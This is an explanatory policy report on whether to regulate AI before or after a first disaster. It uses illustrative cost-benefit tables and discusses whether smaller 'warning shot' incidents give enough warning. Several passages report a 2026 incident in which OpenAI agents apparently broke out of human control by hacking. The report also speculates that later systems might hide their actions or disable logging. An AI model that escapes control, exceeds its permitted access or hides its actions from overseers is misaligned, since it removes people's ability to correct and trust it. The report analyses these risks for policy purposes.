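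The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the chance of a first AI disaster is 2% each year. The chance of at least one within 20 years is then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A government can write rules now or wait until after a disaster. Early rules are somewhat clumsy because nobody has seen a disaster, so they only halve the yearly chance, to 1%. Rules written after a disaster cost the same but cut the yearly chance of another to 0.5%. A government that acted early can also improve its rules after a disaster to make them equally effective.

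| Over 20 years | Wait | Act early |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one disaster | 33% | 18% |
| Average number of years paying for rules, if disasters are survivable | 3.4 | 20 |
| Average number of disasters, if they are survivable | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Average years of output, if the first disaster ends everything | 16.6 | 18.2 |

Acting early prevents 0.16 disasters on average. If each disaster costs half a year's output, that is worth about 8% of one year's output. But acting early also means paying for the rules for 16.6 more years, so it is worthwhile only if the rules cost less than about 0.48% of output a year. Most of the saving from waiting comes from the two thirds of cases in which no disaster happens and nobody ever pays for the rules.

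If nothing can be rebuilt afterwards, nobody can learn from the failure and write a second set of rules. Early action then increases the average number of years of output from 16.6 to 18.2, so it is worth giving up as much as 8.7% of output each year to get it. This counts only output during the 20 years. If reaching the end of that period is worth another 25 years of output, the figure rises to about 29%.

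In an earlier example, regulators guarded against 20 imagined dangers at a total cost of 2% of output a year. If those rules halved the risk, they would be well worth their cost in the permanent case but not in the survivable one. Wiener (2016) makes the same point in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, arguing that the best reason for precaution against rare catastrophes is that we can't learn from experience, and that uncertainty alone is a weaker reason.

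The result depends on two guesses, the size of the risk and how well early rules work:

| Yearly chance without rules | Yearly chance with early rules | Highest worthwhile cost if survivable | Highest worthwhile cost if permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.48% of output | 8.7% of output |
| 2% | 1.8% | 0.09% | 1.8% |

Even weak rules can be worth a lot if the harm would be permanent. But someone who puts the chance of a permanent disaster at 0.02% a year rather than 2% should pay only about 0.1% of output to halve the risk, still counting only the 20 years. People therefore disagree about precaution largely because they disagree about this probability, which nobody can measure. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that tests alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, or a little over 1% a year, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Many other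 experts would give a far lower figure.

The model also assumes that early rules reduce the risk. Gan shows that a delay may not, because an AI model already in use can cause a catastrophe in any month, and a slower developer spends more months exposed to that danger. A delay helps only if the developer uses the time for productive safety research. In Gan's scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control. If the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development, the chance falls to 8%, at a cost of 13% of the value of AI services over five years. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements and on an assumed minimum productivity for safety research.

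A government also has options between waiting and imposing a full set of rules. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator that can learn about a technology either by letting firms expand it or by letting time pass. Expansion is irreversible in the model, so going slowly preserves the option to stop if bad news arrives. The paper proves that when the firm knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm, the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping expansion in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure how far the technology has expanded, but AI has no equivalent of a balance sheet for measuring this.

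### Which AI harms can we learn from?

AI harms differ a great deal in how well they meet the four conditions for learning from a disaster.

| | Faults shared by many deployed systems | AI-assisted cyberattacks | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the first disaster survivable? | Almost certainly | Probably | Unknown for more capable systems |
| Can investigators find the cause? | Usually | Often, but AI's part may be unclear | So far, from transcripts |
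| Will something similar happen again? | Yes | Yes, often | Small incidents yes, but later systems will differ |
| Will the rules last? | Possibly, if customers defend them | Possibly, since attacks are regular reminders | Unclear |

Shared faults fit the financial comparison best. Suppose a popular model starts giving hospitals a wrong drug dose. The developer can reproduce the error, correct the model and test the next version for the same fault, and hospitals have good reason to insist on that test. The main exception is a shared fault that causes harm without an obvious event. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a model that spreads the same bias through hiring, lending and content moderation. Thousands of people may miss out on jobs or loans without anyone noticing a disaster to learn from.

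Cyberattacks mostly fit this pattern too. An attack in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021 caused fuel shortages in the southeastern US. Neither needed capable AI agents, and both were survivable. But attackers also read the new rules. And an attack that permanently destroyed a country's bank records would be much harder to recover from.

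The comparison is weakest for loss of control. The damage from the July incident was small, and OpenAI could reconstruct much of what its agents had done. But the next system will be more capable, and might hide its actions or disable logging. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that when a decision can't be reversed, people have control only if they can prevent it. In such cases, even a good investigation comes too late to help.

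### Could a smaller failure give enough warning?

Many people hope that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", will reveal the larger danger before an unlimited disaster happens. If warning shots are likely and governments respond to them, waiting is much less reckless than the model's permanent case suggests.

Some events have prompted action without doing much harm, which is encouraging. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 killed nobody but pushed the US into reforming its scientific institutions. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that the July incident also had limited consequences. Within weeks, however, it had led to a bill in Congress and prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

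A newsletter post also called *Warning shots* goes further, arguing that governments may act without any disaster. It says that politicians could wait in most past cases because their own lives weren't at risk, but a single AI incident could kill them along with everyone else, so they should treat it like a possible war. The post compares this to nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one. Governments did take them seriously, but the precedent isn't reassuring because they responded by building thousands of the weapons.

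Dario Amodei is a better example of an influential person who changed his position without a catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes him as saying that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". By June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face incident, he was calling for an agency that could block dangerous models.

*Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues against relying on warning shots because an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first. A visible disaster would therefore come from a much weaker system, and governments might respond by restricting only systems like that one. The argument is persuasive for an AI that is patient and already very capable, but less so for systems between these two levels of capability. OpenAI's agents, for example, were clumsy enough to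 get caught.

A warning also has to persuade people. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight requirements for this. The event has to be likely to happen, early enough to act on, shocking, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it, turn against further AI development, and have a suitable policy ready. According to the post, a pandemic started with AI's help would be shocking enough, but people might not blame AI, because its origin could be disputed. Investigators still can't agree on the origin of COVID-19. A pandemic might also make people want more AI, to develop vaccines. Cyberattacks could fail to persuade people because they get worse gradually and people get used to them.

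The July incident did well on the criteria of timing and blame, since OpenAI named its own models. It was less shocking, and people disagreed about what it meant. Nate Soares, who has long called for a halt to AI development, told the Associated Press that it was a warning not to make models smarter (KSAT's *AI models' breakout from human control brings a told-you-so moment* (2026)). In the same report, the computer scientist John Thickstun pointed out that the abilities behind such attacks also help defenders, and that a frightening story suits a company trying to raise money. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the rhetoric "very overblown" because OpenAI had removed the safeguards and was testing the models' ability to hack (Mother Jones' *OpenAI hacking fiasco exposes "deeply insufficient" system to protect the public* (2026)). Klonick (2026) worries in *The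 AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the hype will lead regulators to the wrong fixes.

Even people who understand a warning may have reasons to ignore it. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two employees told OpenAI executives that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time.

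*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains how competition can produce this result. Suppose a developer thinks a disaster is 10% likely if it wins the race and 15% likely if its rival wins. If the disaster would do 100 units of damage, winning reduces the expected damage by 5 units. If a warning shot persuades the developer that the disaster would do 200 units of damage, winning reduces the expected damage by 10, so the developer has more reason to hurry. In this model, a warning slows the race only if it leads to a change in what developers gain or lose, such as legal liability for the damage.

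The response so far roughly fits this model. After the July incident, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access, which does little to set them back in the race, and those evaluators have no power to stop anything. That could change if Congress passes a binding law. But finance also had a warning in 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, and rules on derivatives became looser afterward.
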